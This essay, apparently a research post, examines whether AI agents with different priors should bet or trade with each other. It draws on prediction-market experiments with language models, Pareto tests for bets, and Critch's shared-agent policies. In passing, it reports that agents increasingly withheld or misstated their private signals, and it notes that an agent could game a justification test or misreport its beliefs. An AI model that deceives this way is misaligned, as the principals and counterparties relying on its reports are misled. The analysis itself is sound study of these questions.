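1. Agent 1 sees two Yes signals. The contract pays only if agent 1's own signal is No, so agent 1 sets the price at 0.5. It would have done the same after seeing one Yes and one No, but two No signals would have led it to set the price at 0.
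2. Agent 2 also sees two Yes signals and leaves the price at 0.5. If agent 3's signal had been No, agent 2 would have realised that its own must be Yes, because agent 1 would otherwise have seen two No signals. It would then have known that exactly two signals were Yes, and moved the price to 1.
3. Agent 3 notices that agent 2 didn't move the price. Its own signal must therefore be Yes, so all three are, and it moves the price to 0.

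The crucial information is that a price did not change. Similarly, in Aumann's four-state example, A's second announcement of 1/2 was informative only because A could have announced a different number.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models in 12 teams. In the median market, the final price gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.91. The median was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in the second hardest, and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than chance. People in similar experiments also rarely reason more than two steps about what others know.

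In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth.

| Version | Four most capable teams in January | Newer models in April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the newer models failed just as often, but usually by leaving the price near 0.5, which they did in two-thirds of the markets. They ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer in 10.4% of the markets, compared with 30.3% for the January teams as a whole. All of these models knew the well-known puzzle behind this version, in which people can see everyone's hat except their own. The January models could describe it fairly accurately when asked, but none of them seems to have recognised it in the market.

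Milgrom and Stokey's five-signal bet requires a similar chain of reasoning, and agents that can follow only the first step or two would accept the bet. However, failing to infer what others know doesn't always lead to betting. Two agents that are both stuck at a probability of 0.5 have no reason to bet with each other, though an agent that has solved the puzzle could sell either of them a worthless contract for 50 cents. Models released since April may be able to follow the whole chain, but they will also have to judge whether the other agents can. If agent 2 leaves the price at 0.5 out of confusion, agent 3 can't infer anything from it.

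The experiment also gives some evidence on whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones. The three agents' total profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome, so once these are fixed, any extra profit for one agent comes from the others. Galanis estimated that an agent's profit rises by about £14 for each point of its own score on an index of model capability and falls by about £11 for each point of its team's average. By these estimates, if one agent's score were 10 points higher, raising the team's average by 3.3 points, that agent would gain about £104 and each teammate would lose about £37. This is closer to a transfer from weaker agents to stronger ones than anything in *Machine Spirits*, but only four of the 12 teams combined different models.

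The agents lost an average of £46 each to the market maker in the first 1,772 markets, though perfect reasoners would have gained £25. Perfect reasoners would stop trading after three turns, when everyone has traded once. Six-turn markets had about 540 more shares traded than three-turn markets, and nine-turn markets had about 1,040 more, but neither was measurably more accurate. The extra trading fits the definition of churn. Letting the agents post public comments had no measurable effect on accuracy either, although an honest exchange of signals would have settled the question at once. The agents became more inclined to withhold or misstate their signals as the versions got harder.

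### Copies of one model that bet with each other

A market maker gives agents a reason to trade that the no-trade theorem excludes, because its starting price contains no information and anyone who knows more can profit from it. A stricter test would let agents trade only with each other. The closest published experiment to this appears to be in Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), though it was designed to study how the wait before a contract pays affects the market.

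Maresca gave ten copies of GPT-5.2 $10,000 each and let them trade contracts on a single event for ten rounds. As on Kalshi, one agent could bet on the event only if another bet against it. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%. Each agent saw the results of its own 200 random draws, made with the true probability, but apart from that knew only that the probability lay between 0 and 1. The agents had no risks to insure against, and since all had the same number of draws, none had reason to think itself better informed. If they had a common prior and learned what they could from each other's offers, they had no reason to bet.

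When the event was only four days away, the agents ended up with 75% of their wealth in contracts, on average. They traded about $135,000 worth, more than all the money they started with. If a bet on an unlikely event costs 5 cents, the other side costs 95, so nearly all the money comes from agents betting on the likely outcome. Those agents would have put in about $71,000 of the roughly $75,000 in contracts. They would usually win a little, but about one time in 20 they would lose everything they had staked.

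They took this risk over very small disagreements. With a true probability of 5%, the share of successes in 200 draws has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Copies of one model sometimes adopted different priors, but this contributed much less to the disagreements than private information did. The summaries of the agents' reasoning showed them using one of two standard priors, the same two that Morris gave the traders in his model of learning. After ten successes in 200 draws, one prior gives a probability of 11/202, or 5.4%, and the other gives 10.5/201, or 5.2%, a gap of only 0.2 points.

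The trading didn't pool the agents' information either. The final market price was off by 2.0 percentage points. A single agent relying on its own draws would be off by about 1.2 points on average, and an agent that saw all 2,000 draws by about 0.4. Prices became less accurate as the rounds went on.

The agents' instructions may account for some of the betting. Maresca told five agents that they had a high tolerance for risk and five that they had a medium tolerance. The no-trade theorem doesn't apply to an agent that takes "high tolerance" to mean that it likes risk. But the agents with medium tolerance also put about 65% of their wealth into contracts. The lack of alternative investments mattered more. When the event was two years away and the agents could instead earn a safe 8% over that time, or an expected 20% with some risk, they ended with only 17% of their wealth in contracts. When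 the exchange paid interest on open positions, as Kalshi now does, they ended with 62% in contracts. The agents could evidently decline a bet when they had a better use for the money, but the other side's willingness to bet didn't deter them in the same way.

### Telling priors from information and noise

None of these experiments isolates the effect of different priors. In Ouyang and Sui's single-model markets, every agent started with the same model, instructions and portfolio, so their first disagreements could come only from random variation in their answers. After that, each agent had its own notes and trading record, so later disagreements could grow out of that early variation. The agents also all knew the asset's value and were forecasting its price, which required guessing how the others would behave. Ouyang and Sui's estimate of 216.8 combines single-model and mixed markets, so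 it can't show whether agents built on different models disagree more than copies of the same model do.

Saxena and colleagues found that copies of the same model disagreed with each other for all of their 15 models except Gemini-3-Flash. They also found that switching a model's reasoning on or off can change its beliefs, even when its training and information stay the same. Qwen3-14B formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Two copies of a model with different reasoning settings might therefore bet with each other as readily as two different models.

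Several other experiments involve bets between models, but each leaves out something that a test of the theory needs:

- In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, three models play a simplified form of poker against each other. These are true zero-sum bets, but the deck of cards gives every player the same prior.
- In the system designed by Luo and colleagues, a model's wager can depend only on the question and its own information. It can't respond to another model's offer, so it has no chance to become suspicious.
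- Begin and colleagues, who found strongly correlated errors among copies of one model, instructed their traders to "Find Truth, bet on it". An agent with that instruction is less likely to ask whether it should bet at all.

A direct test would offer two agents a bet against each other at several prices, let either one decline, and vary their models and information separately.

| Models | Information | Should they bet? | If they do bet, the likely reason is |
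|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | The same | No | Random variation in their answers |
| Two copies | Different | No | Failure to consider what the other side knows |
| Two different models | The same | Only if their priors differ | Different priors, once the experimenter has ruled out random variation |
| Two different models | Different | Only if their priors differ | Unclear until they swap information |

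The experimenter can rule out random variation by averaging many answers from each agent before offering the bet. For the last row, the experimenter can use the swap test based on Gagnon-Bartsch's result. If the same agent still wants to buy after the swap, different priors are the more likely explanation.

The test should also vary what the agents are told about each other. An experimenter could tell an agent that it is betting against a copy of itself with the same documents, a different model with the same documents, or a model that has seen more documents. An agent that follows the theory would refuse to bet against the copy, might bet against the different model, and would require a better price to bet against the model that has seen more. If the agent bets equally often in all three cases, it isn't using what it was told about the other agent, and its bets are poor evidence of a different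 prior.

Two models given the same documents about the Federal Reserve may still have read different things in training, which an experimenter can't equalise. An invented event avoids this problem. Maresca's random draws would work well if there were far fewer of them, because a prior has more influence when there is less evidence. After two draws without a success, one of the two priors that GPT-5.2 used gives a probability of 25% and the other about 17%. Two agents with these different priors would then have an 8-point gap to bet on, even if each knew what the other had seen and how it had reasoned.

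## Is a bet that both agents want really a gain?

Economists usually count a trade as a gain if it is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. A and B's bet on a rate cut is a Pareto improvement by their own beliefs, since each expects to profit. But if both agents' expected gains are calculated with the same probability, they add up to zero, so they can't both be positive.

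Economists often defend new financial markets by arguing that they allow more Pareto improvements. If A and B's bet isn't a real gain, that defence doesn't apply to a market that people use mainly for betting.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The Pareto principle holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2016), which dates from 1997, objects that the principle ignores people's reasons. When people prefer the same thing for different reasons, the paper calls their agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no moral force.

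The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group deciding whether an amendment should need a two-thirds majority. The amendment's supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone therefore votes for the two-thirds rule, although at least one side is wrong about the outcome.

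Mongin's argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. Each person may have a good reason for the shared preference, and the problem arises only when those reasons are combined. He also warned against confusing preference with welfare. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though he would be better off overall if he quit, so a new market may not make people better off even if they would all choose it.

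People can also agree on the probabilities that matter to a choice and still be misled. In an example from *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), three horses are due to race. One agent privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and another learns that horse 2 can't. If each considers the two remaining horses equally likely to win, both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that horse 1 or horse 2 will win, even though their combined information shows that horse 3 will win. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that spurious unanimity is possible even among people who hold the same *set* of probabilities, as cautious agents with imprecise beliefs might.

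### The no-betting-Pareto test

People often trade because their tastes differ, so if agreeing for different reasons always made an agreement spurious, ordinary trade might be suspect too. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) uses two examples to distinguish trade based on different tastes from betting based on different beliefs.

In one example, Alice and Bob have an apple and a banana each. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, and Bob has the opposite taste, so Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple. In another, Ann and Bill have $1 each. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 probability that oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the probability is 1/3. They bet their dollars, so Ann will have all $2 if the price is above $100, and Bill will have it otherwise. By their own beliefs, each one's expected wealth rises from $1 to $1.33.

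The two examples are mathematically the same. Apples correspond to dollars received if oil is expensive, and bananas to dollars received if it is cheap. But Alice can't be mistaken about which fruit she likes, whereas Ann and Bill can't both have the right probability.

A trade passes the no-betting-Pareto test, a more exact version of the earlier check for speculation, if it meets two conditions:

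1. Everyone whom the trade affects prefers it by their own beliefs.
2. There is at least one belief such that, if they all held it, they would all still prefer the trade.

If the probability of expensive oil is p, Ann's expected gain is 2p − 1 dollars and Bill's is 1 − 2p. These can't both be positive, so the bet fails. More generally, a bet fails if the parties' wealth didn't depend on the outcome beforehand, the trade only moves money between them, and none of them likes risk. Someone who doesn't like risk will exchange a certain sum for an uncertain one only if the uncertain sum is larger on average. Since the trade doesn't change the total, the averages can't all rise under a shared belief.

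A deal that shares risk can pass the test even when the parties disagree about the odds. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She thinks the chance of success is 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he doesn't mind risk and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so he expects to gain whenever the chance of success is above about 18%. Agnes expects to gain whenever it is above zero. The deal passes because both would want it if they both thought the chance was, say, 50%.

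The shared belief is hypothetical and needn't lie between the parties' own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if two people disagree, at least one is wrong, and both may be. Allowing such beliefs also makes the test easier to apply. The parties show that a trade meets the first condition by agreeing to it. To check the second, an observer needs to know their finances and attitudes to risk but not their probabilities, which is useful when the traders are AI agents whose beliefs are hard to measure.

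One weakness of this test is that its result can depend on how the parties divide up their trades. The company in the earlier hedging example needed 60,000 contracts at 52 cents to protect itself against the Fed leaving rates alone. If it buys 90,000 at once, it will have $53,200 after a cut and $83,200 otherwise, compared with $100,000 and $40,000 if it had bought none. If both sides gave "no cut" a probability of 0.51, the trading firm would expect to profit, and the company would still gain if it were about as averse to risk as a Kelly bettor, so the purchase passes. But if the company reaches the same position by buying 60,000 contracts first and 30,000 later, the second purchase fails because the company is already fully insured.

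### Two other tests

A stricter test requires every party to gain under every party's actual belief. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) call this unanimity Pareto dominance and explain it as a matter of good faith. If Ann is confident of her own probability, she must think that Bill is making a mistake by betting with her and that she is taking advantage of it.

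The paper illustrates the difference with Ada, who has a business idea like Agnes's but must work 16 hours a day for three years to carry it out. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, while her investor, Babbage, thinks it has a 30% chance. Suppose she would need at least $1.5 million to make the work worthwhile, and she values each extra dollar equally. Her half of the profit is worth $4.05 million on average if the chance is 90%, but only $1.35 million if it is 30%. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they agreed on 90%. It fails the unanimity test because Babbage, who profits from Ada's decision, would advise his own daughter against it.

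The third test concerns the parties' joint welfare. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, introduce it with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that it was natural down, and Bob was 90% sure that it wasn't. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

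An outcome is belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. Under Joe's belief, the bet costs Bob $85 on average and earns Joe $35. Both would do better if Bob handed Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. Under Bob's belief, the same is true with the roles reversed, and for every belief in between, some payment would leave both better off than the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues also have a simpler version, which checks whether the sum of the parties' expected utilities falls under every such belief.

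Under the no-betting test, the pillow bet doesn't count as an improvement, but the test can't rank leaving the pillow alone above the bet, because Joe and Bob both prefer the bet. The belief-neutral criterion ranks leaving the pillow alone higher.

The tests can also give opposite results. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can invest them in a joint project with three possible outcomes.

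| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail receives | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Bart receives | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Together, compared with 4 if they don't invest | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. If they both considered the three states equally likely, each would expect 7/3 units, more than 2, so the project passes the no-betting test. But neither believes state 3 is possible. Under any weighted average of their actual beliefs, they turn 4 units into 3, so the project is a loss by the total-welfare version of the belief-neutral criterion.

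Gilboa and colleagues defend their answer by arguing that two people who are certain of contradictory things may also be wrong to rule out state 3. They admit that, by this reasoning, someone could make any trade pass by adding a state in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss". An AI agent that had to justify its trades by naming a shared belief could use the same trick unless someone else chose the list of states.

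The next table applies all three tests to these examples, using the total-welfare version of the belief-neutral criterion with equal weight on each party.

| Trade | No-betting test | Unanimity test | Belief-neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes and Barry's company | Passes | Passes | Gain |
| Ada and Babbage's company | Passes | Fails | Gain |
| Abigail and Bart's project | Passes | Fails | Loss |
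| The pillow bet | Fails | Fails | Loss |
| The pillow bet, if the pillow may be poisonous | Fails | Fails | Undecided |

In the last row, Bob is 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, and he gains $100 if a poisonous pillow is removed. Joe and Bob together lose $35 on average from the bet according to Joe's belief, but gain $85 according to Bob's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases.

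Under the belief-neutral criterion, A and B's bet is neither a gain nor a loss if they are risk-neutral and pay no fees, because it only moves money between them. If they are instead Kelly bettors with $100 each, the bet described earlier leaves them with the same combined utility as if each had $96.21 after a rate cut and $94.28 otherwise. Both amounts are below $100, so the bet lowers their total utility whatever the Fed does, and it is a loss under any belief about interest rates.

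Brunnermeier and colleagues designed the criterion for cases in which a planner knows that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They set aside rational agents who differ only in their priors. The criterion is therefore a better fit for language models that state 90% confidence whether or not they are right than for two well-calibrated models that disagree about an unprecedented event. The no-betting test doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are distorted.

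### The case for letting agents bet

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two investors from betting if they know that they disagree only about probabilities, still want to bet, and will harm nobody else. He finds the ordinary Pareto principle more persuasive than the newer tests. He adds that an investor who thinks the market is in a bubble needs to trade with people who disagree, and he doubts that rules should curb contrarian trades.

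The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl take the opposite view. They argue that gambling exposes people to risk without reducing anyone else's, and propose an agency that would approve a new financial product only if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. Brunnermeier and colleagues reply to the argument from consent by treating the bet as a kind of harm to others. Joe believes that he gains less from the bet than Bob loses. Bob disagrees, but he believes the same about his own gain and Joe's loss.

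Duffie also questions whether beliefs deserve different treatment from tastes, since either can lead to the same choices. If one agent may buy the contract because it needs money more after a cut, he sees no principle that forbids another from buying it because it thinks a cut is likely. Gilboa and colleagues answer that people treat beliefs and tastes differently in practice. They ask experts about probabilities and try to change each other's minds with evidence, but they don't ask an expert whether they should like apples. Gayer and colleagues add that a probability becomes irrelevant once the outcome is known, while the money won or lost still matters to the person. This seems right for AI agents, whose developers can compare their forecasts with what happened, but it doesn't help an observer who sees only the trades.

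Duffie's practical objection is that regulators would struggle to tell speculation from other trading. An agent accused of speculating can claim to be hedging a risk the regulator can't see. Market makers also take risks in the hope of profit, but their trades let others buy and sell quickly. On an anonymous exchange, an algorithm may split one order among many counterparties, leaving the regulator no single pair of traders to question. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that parties to a large deal could show a regulator their positions and a single belief that would justify the trade for all of them. The regulator would specify how much risk aversion to assume, for example more for a pension fund than for a hedge fund. The regulator wouldn't have to establish what the parties really believe, but the test would still fail if a party didn't disclose an exposure.

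Even a regulator who knew everything would find hedging and betting mixed in the same contract. Suppose A will have $5 if the Fed cuts rates and $15 if it doesn't, and B will have the reverse, amounts taken from a model by Brunnermeier and colleagues in which the agents have logarithmic utility. If both think a cut has a one-half chance, they will trade until each has $10 in either case. If they disagree, they will trade past that point.

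| A's and B's probabilities of a cut | What A has after a cut | What A has after no cut | Joint result compared with no trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $10 | $10 | Much better |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | $14 | $6 | Slightly better |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | $16 | $4 | Worse |

In each row, B has the rest of the $20. The same contract therefore helps the pair when their disagreement is small compared with the risks they need to insure, and harms them when the disagreement is large. Banning the contract would also stop the useful part of the trade.

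Another defence is that bets produce information for others. In the wagering system that Luo and colleagues designed for language models, each model expects to do best by reporting its belief honestly, whatever the other models think. It wagers more when it expects a larger advantage over the others' forecasts, and nothing when it expects none. The wagers therefore show how confident each model is, which a simple average of forecasts would not.

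Betting can also motivate research that would otherwise not happen. Brunnermeier and colleagues extend their model so that A can pay to find out whether the two agents face any risks worth insuring. When A trades on what it learns, B learns it too. If they have the same beliefs, A receives only half the benefit and may decide the research isn't worth its cost. If they disagree, A also expects the information to help it profit more from betting against B, so it will pay more. But larger bets make both agents' wealth less certain, which reduces the research's value to the pair. A moderate disagreement can therefore correct the shortage of research, while a large one can lead A to buy research that leaves the pair worse off. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that policy proposals still range from subsidising information gathering to taxing trades.

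Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that any ban on belief-driven bets will be inconsistent. They propose three conditions for a regulator:

- It allows every trade in which all the parties have the same belief and expect to gain.
- If it allows several unrelated trades of this kind, it allows them together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows either one alone.

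They prove that only a regulator that allows every trade the parties want can meet all three conditions. Adding two people to the oil-price bet shows why. Cai shares Ann's belief and will have $2 if oil is expensive but only 10 cents if it is cheap. Djal shares Bill's belief and will have 10 cents if oil is expensive but $2 if it is cheap. Cai wants to insure himself by giving up $1 when oil is expensive in return for $1 when it is cheap, and Ann wants the other side of that trade. They agree about the probability, so the regulator allows it. For the same reason, it allows Bill to trade with Djal, and by the second condition it allows both trades together.

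But everyone would end up with the same money if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. If only the final positions matter, the regulator has allowed that pair of trades too. The third condition then requires it to allow Ann and Bill's bet on its own.

The no-betting and unanimity tests both violate the second condition, which Crès and Tvede acknowledge is the contentious one. They even give an example that counts against the condition. Two people must each decide whether to take a pink pill. One is sure that taking it will save his life and refusing it will kill him, and the other is sure of the reverse. A regulator who hears from only one of them has no reason to object to his choice, but after hearing from both, the regulator knows that one of them is about to die. Crès and Tvede still think intervening whenever people act on incompatible beliefs would be too intrusive.

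The proof shows that Ann and Bill's bet is hard to isolate on an exchange, not that it benefits them. Who trades with whom on an exchange may be an accident of the matching system. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by checking whether a trader's whole portfolio becomes more or less risky, as long as it could see all of it.

### Whose beliefs count when an agent bets for someone else

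The argument from consent is strongest when people bet their own money on their own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine someone extending it to any adult who knowingly bets, but not to an institution that manages other people's savings. They would object if a pension fund offered its members half the market's return and defended this by saying it had adopted a more optimistic belief than the market's. Gayer and colleagues would also be troubled if two retirement funds made a trade that failed the no-betting test.

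When an AI agent loses a bet, its principal bears the loss. Suppose A's principal and B's principal both think the probability of a rate cut is 0.5, but A bets as if it were 0.7 and B as if it were 0.4. A pays B 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 if rates are cut. Under the principals' shared belief, A's principal loses 5 cents on average and B's gains 5 cents. The bet is therefore a Pareto improvement according to the agents' beliefs, but not according to their principals' beliefs.

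A principal's current belief counts, but so does the belief she would hold after hearing her agent's forecast. People often hire an adviser because they expect the adviser to know better, and an agent that could act only on its principal's probabilities would be of little use as a forecaster. If A's principal would adopt 0.7 on hearing A's forecast, A is acting on a belief that she accepts. But she should also hear that another agent gives 0.4. If she has no reason to trust one agent more than the other, she might settle on the average, 0.55, at which she expects no gain from the bet. If A has a better record on similar questions, she might settle on a higher figure and still want to bet.

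A reasonable standard is whether the principal would still want the bet after learning how the agent arrived at its probability and that the other side disagrees. If a customer tells an agent to bet on a rate cut because she expects one, she has supplied the belief herself. But a customer who only asks for good returns hasn't agreed to any particular prior, and probably doesn't know that a change of model or a sentence in the agent's instructions could reverse the bet. The no-betting test is a sensible default for her because it allows the agent to insure her against risks but not to gamble on a disagreement she doesn't know about.

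The principal's attitude to risk matters too. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow that Joe and Bob might have enjoyed their bet enough to justify ruining a pillow, but an agent's readiness to bet is no evidence that its principal enjoys betting. The agent also needs to know what else the principal owns, since the same contract may insure one principal and expose another to a new risk.

One company may supply the agents on both sides of a bet. Gayer and colleagues say they would be troubled by a financial intermediary that could balance its books only by persuading one customer that a stock was sure to rise and another that it was sure to fall. If the company's agents gave the two principals opposite forecasts and the company collected a fee when the principals bet, it would be doing much the same thing, even if each agent sincerely reported its own probability.

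## What happens when AI agents with different priors negotiate or act jointly?

Agents with different priors can bet things other than money. For example, two companies that share one AI agent can bet control of it by agreeing that it will favour one company or the other depending on what happens. If companies instead use separate agents to negotiate, each agent has to guess what the other believes.

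### A shared agent that rewards accurate predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties that build one machine to act for both. The parties may want different things and disagree about how the machine's environment works. Before they switch it on, they choose a policy, which specifies the machine's action after every possible sequence of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by its own beliefs.

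Critch assumes that the policy and the parties' beliefs are common knowledge, and that neither party wants to revise its beliefs further. A "persistent disagreement" that the machine can't resolve is enough, and different priors can produce one.

Under these assumptions, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w_A and w_B, adding up to 1, such that the machine always chooses the action that maximises

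w_A × P_A(observations so far) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations so far) × E_B[U_B].

P_A is the probability of those observations under A's beliefs, given the machine's actions. E_A[U_A] is the utility A expects from the action, given everything observed and the rest of the policy. The machine therefore uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party, and multiplies each party's weight by how well its beliefs predicted the observations.

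The first step of the proof is that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. This holds because the machine can choose at random between policies, which makes the set of expected-utility pairs it can offer convex. Each party's expected utility is a sum over possible observations, weighted by that party's probabilities, so the machine can maximise the total by choosing the best action separately for each sequence of observations. This gives the formula above. If the parties have the same beliefs, their multipliers are always equal, so the relative weights never change. Harsanyi had already derived the fixed-weight rule for that case.

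In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice everything when it sees red and Bob everything when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The colour matters to them only as something to bet on. Critch proves that every robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities is worse than the colour-based rule for at least one of them.

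Suppose A and B share an agent that watches the next two Federal Reserve meetings and then allocates a computing cluster. They value the cluster as Alice and Bob value the cake, and they start with equal weights. A assigns a probability of 0.7 to a rate cut at each meeting, B assigns 0.4, and both treat the meetings as independent. If the Fed cuts rates at the first meeting, the weights become 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so A's share of the total is 64%. A second cut makes the weights 0.245 and 0.08, which raises A's share to 75%. The agent gives one party the whole cluster if that party's share is above two-thirds, and otherwise divides it equally.

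| Outcome of the two meetings | A's multiplier | B's multiplier | A's share of the weight | Who gets the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cuts | 0.49 | 0.16 | 75% | A |
| One cut, in either order | 0.21 | 0.24 | 47% | Half each |
| No cuts | 0.09 | 0.36 | 20% | B |

By its own beliefs, A expects 0.49 × 30 + 0.42 × 20 = 23.1, and B expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4. Both prefer this policy to always halving the cluster, which would give them 20 each.

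The parties may not report their beliefs honestly, a problem that Critch leaves for future work. In this example, A would gain by understating how much it disagrees with B. If A claimed a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.7, it would still get the whole cluster after two cuts and would also get half after no cuts. A would then expect 24.9, while B would expect only 16.8.

### A bet over control

Critch describes a machine with such a policy as a device for settling bets. Each observation changes the parties' weights by the same rule that moves money between Kelly bettors. In the earlier run of 100 bets, B would therefore lose nearly all its influence over what the agent does, instead of its money. A bettor who is losing money can stop, but B gave up that choice when it accepted the policy.

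In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind. It moved around a grid with two goals, one valued by each principal. Principal 1 believed that every move would succeed, while Principal 2 believed that the ground was icy and that each move would fail with probability 0.2.

In a world without ice, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's after eight successful moves. Each success had multiplied principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's by 1/0.8, which increased it about sixfold in total. However, eight successes in a row would happen 17% of the time even on ice, so a principal can lose influence through bad luck as well as inaccurate beliefs.

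In the icy world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it. Desai and colleagues worried that a losing principal might then want to abandon the arrangement, so they simulated what each principal would expect when it lost, as the agent moved. Principal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned away from its goal, while principal 1 knew at once that it would get nothing.

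Abram Demski argues in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* that such bets are hard to explain as self-interest. Kelly betting suits an agent with logarithmic utility, but utility isn't usually logarithmic in influence. A small change in weight often has no effect unless it crosses a tipping point, where it can reverse a decision. In the cluster example, A gains nothing when its share rises from 50% to 64%, but gets the whole cluster once its share passes two-thirds. Selfish parties would bet only when the bet could move a weight across a tipping point, yet the weights move after every observation. Demski concludes that the parties are betting for the good of the group, because moving the weights this way keeps the joint policy Pareto optimal.

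Letting the weights change need not benefit every member. Suppose A starts with 36% of the weight. An agent with fixed weights would always halve the cluster, because it excludes A only if A's weight is below one-third. With changing weights, A gets half after two cuts and nothing otherwise. By their own beliefs, A then expects 9.8 and B expects 28.4, instead of 20 each. The weighted total rises from 20 to 21.7, but A would rather keep the weights fixed, so it should demand a larger starting weight before agreeing to let them change.

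The parties can't solve this by betting more cautiously. Smaller bets can protect an inaccurate agent's money, but a commenter on Demski's post notes that the weights would then change too little, so later decisions would depend on the wrong weights.

### Whether the parties really gain

Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity applies to these policies, because A and B each accept the policy expecting to win the bet. Splitting the cluster equally gives them a total utility of 40, while giving it all to one of them gives only 30. Under any single belief, their expected utilities therefore add up to at most 40 and can't both be above 20, so the policy fails the no-betting-Pareto test. If their utilities are comparable, the bet also reduces their total utility by a quarter whenever one of them takes the whole cluster, whereas a bet in money leaves the total amount of money unchanged.

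Critch doesn't recommend following the theorem exactly. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, he said that it describes what Pareto optimality requires and that the result could be quite unfair. He studied it because parties cooperate only if each expects the joint plan to be better than acting alone. Suppose B could get 20.2 on its own. It would refuse to share an agent that always halved the cluster, but it would accept one from which it expected 20.4. If the true probability of a cut were 0.7 at each meeting, B would have joined because of its mistaken beliefs and would get only 11.1 on average.

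Critch calls this a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. He doesn't want people to join an arrangement that steadily takes control away from them, but he also fears that countries or companies will fight over powerful AI systems if they can't agree to share them. He would like the parties to exchange information first, so that fewer of them join by mistake.

Exchanging information would also bring the parties closer to the theorem's assumptions. Critch told Filan that people rarely have common knowledge of what they disagree about, and that a longer conversation usually uncovers a misunderstanding or a difference in information. If B knows something that A doesn't, A should want to learn it before agreeing to a policy. Critch's paper suggests that A might give up some weight in exchange for the information.

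### Threats and the prior selection problem

Separate agents have no joint policy to settle their disagreements. The standard theory of games with private information assumes that the players share a prior over that information, but companies that train their agents separately can't count on this. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems call finding a suitable shared prior the "prior selection problem".

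Negotiation can go wrong when one agent threatens another. Suppose one agent demands $20 from another and threatens to do $100 of damage if it isn't paid. Some agents can bind themselves to carry out a threat, while others can only bluff, and the target can't tell which kind it faces.

| The target's choice | Target's loss if the threat is binding | Target's loss if it is a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $20 | $20 |
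| Refuse | $100 | $0 |

The target should pay if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threat is binding. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatener, so the threatener will bind itself only if it expects the target to pay. The threatener predicts the target's choice by assuming that they both have the same prior.

| Threatener's prior that such a threat is binding | Target's prior | Result |
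|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | The target pays |
| 10% | 10% | No binding threat |
| 10% | 30% | No binding threat, though the target would have paid |
| 30% | 10% | The threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and both suffer |

If the agents share a prior, the threatener never carries out a threat. The worst outcome occurs only if the threatener's prior is above 20% and the target's is below 20%.

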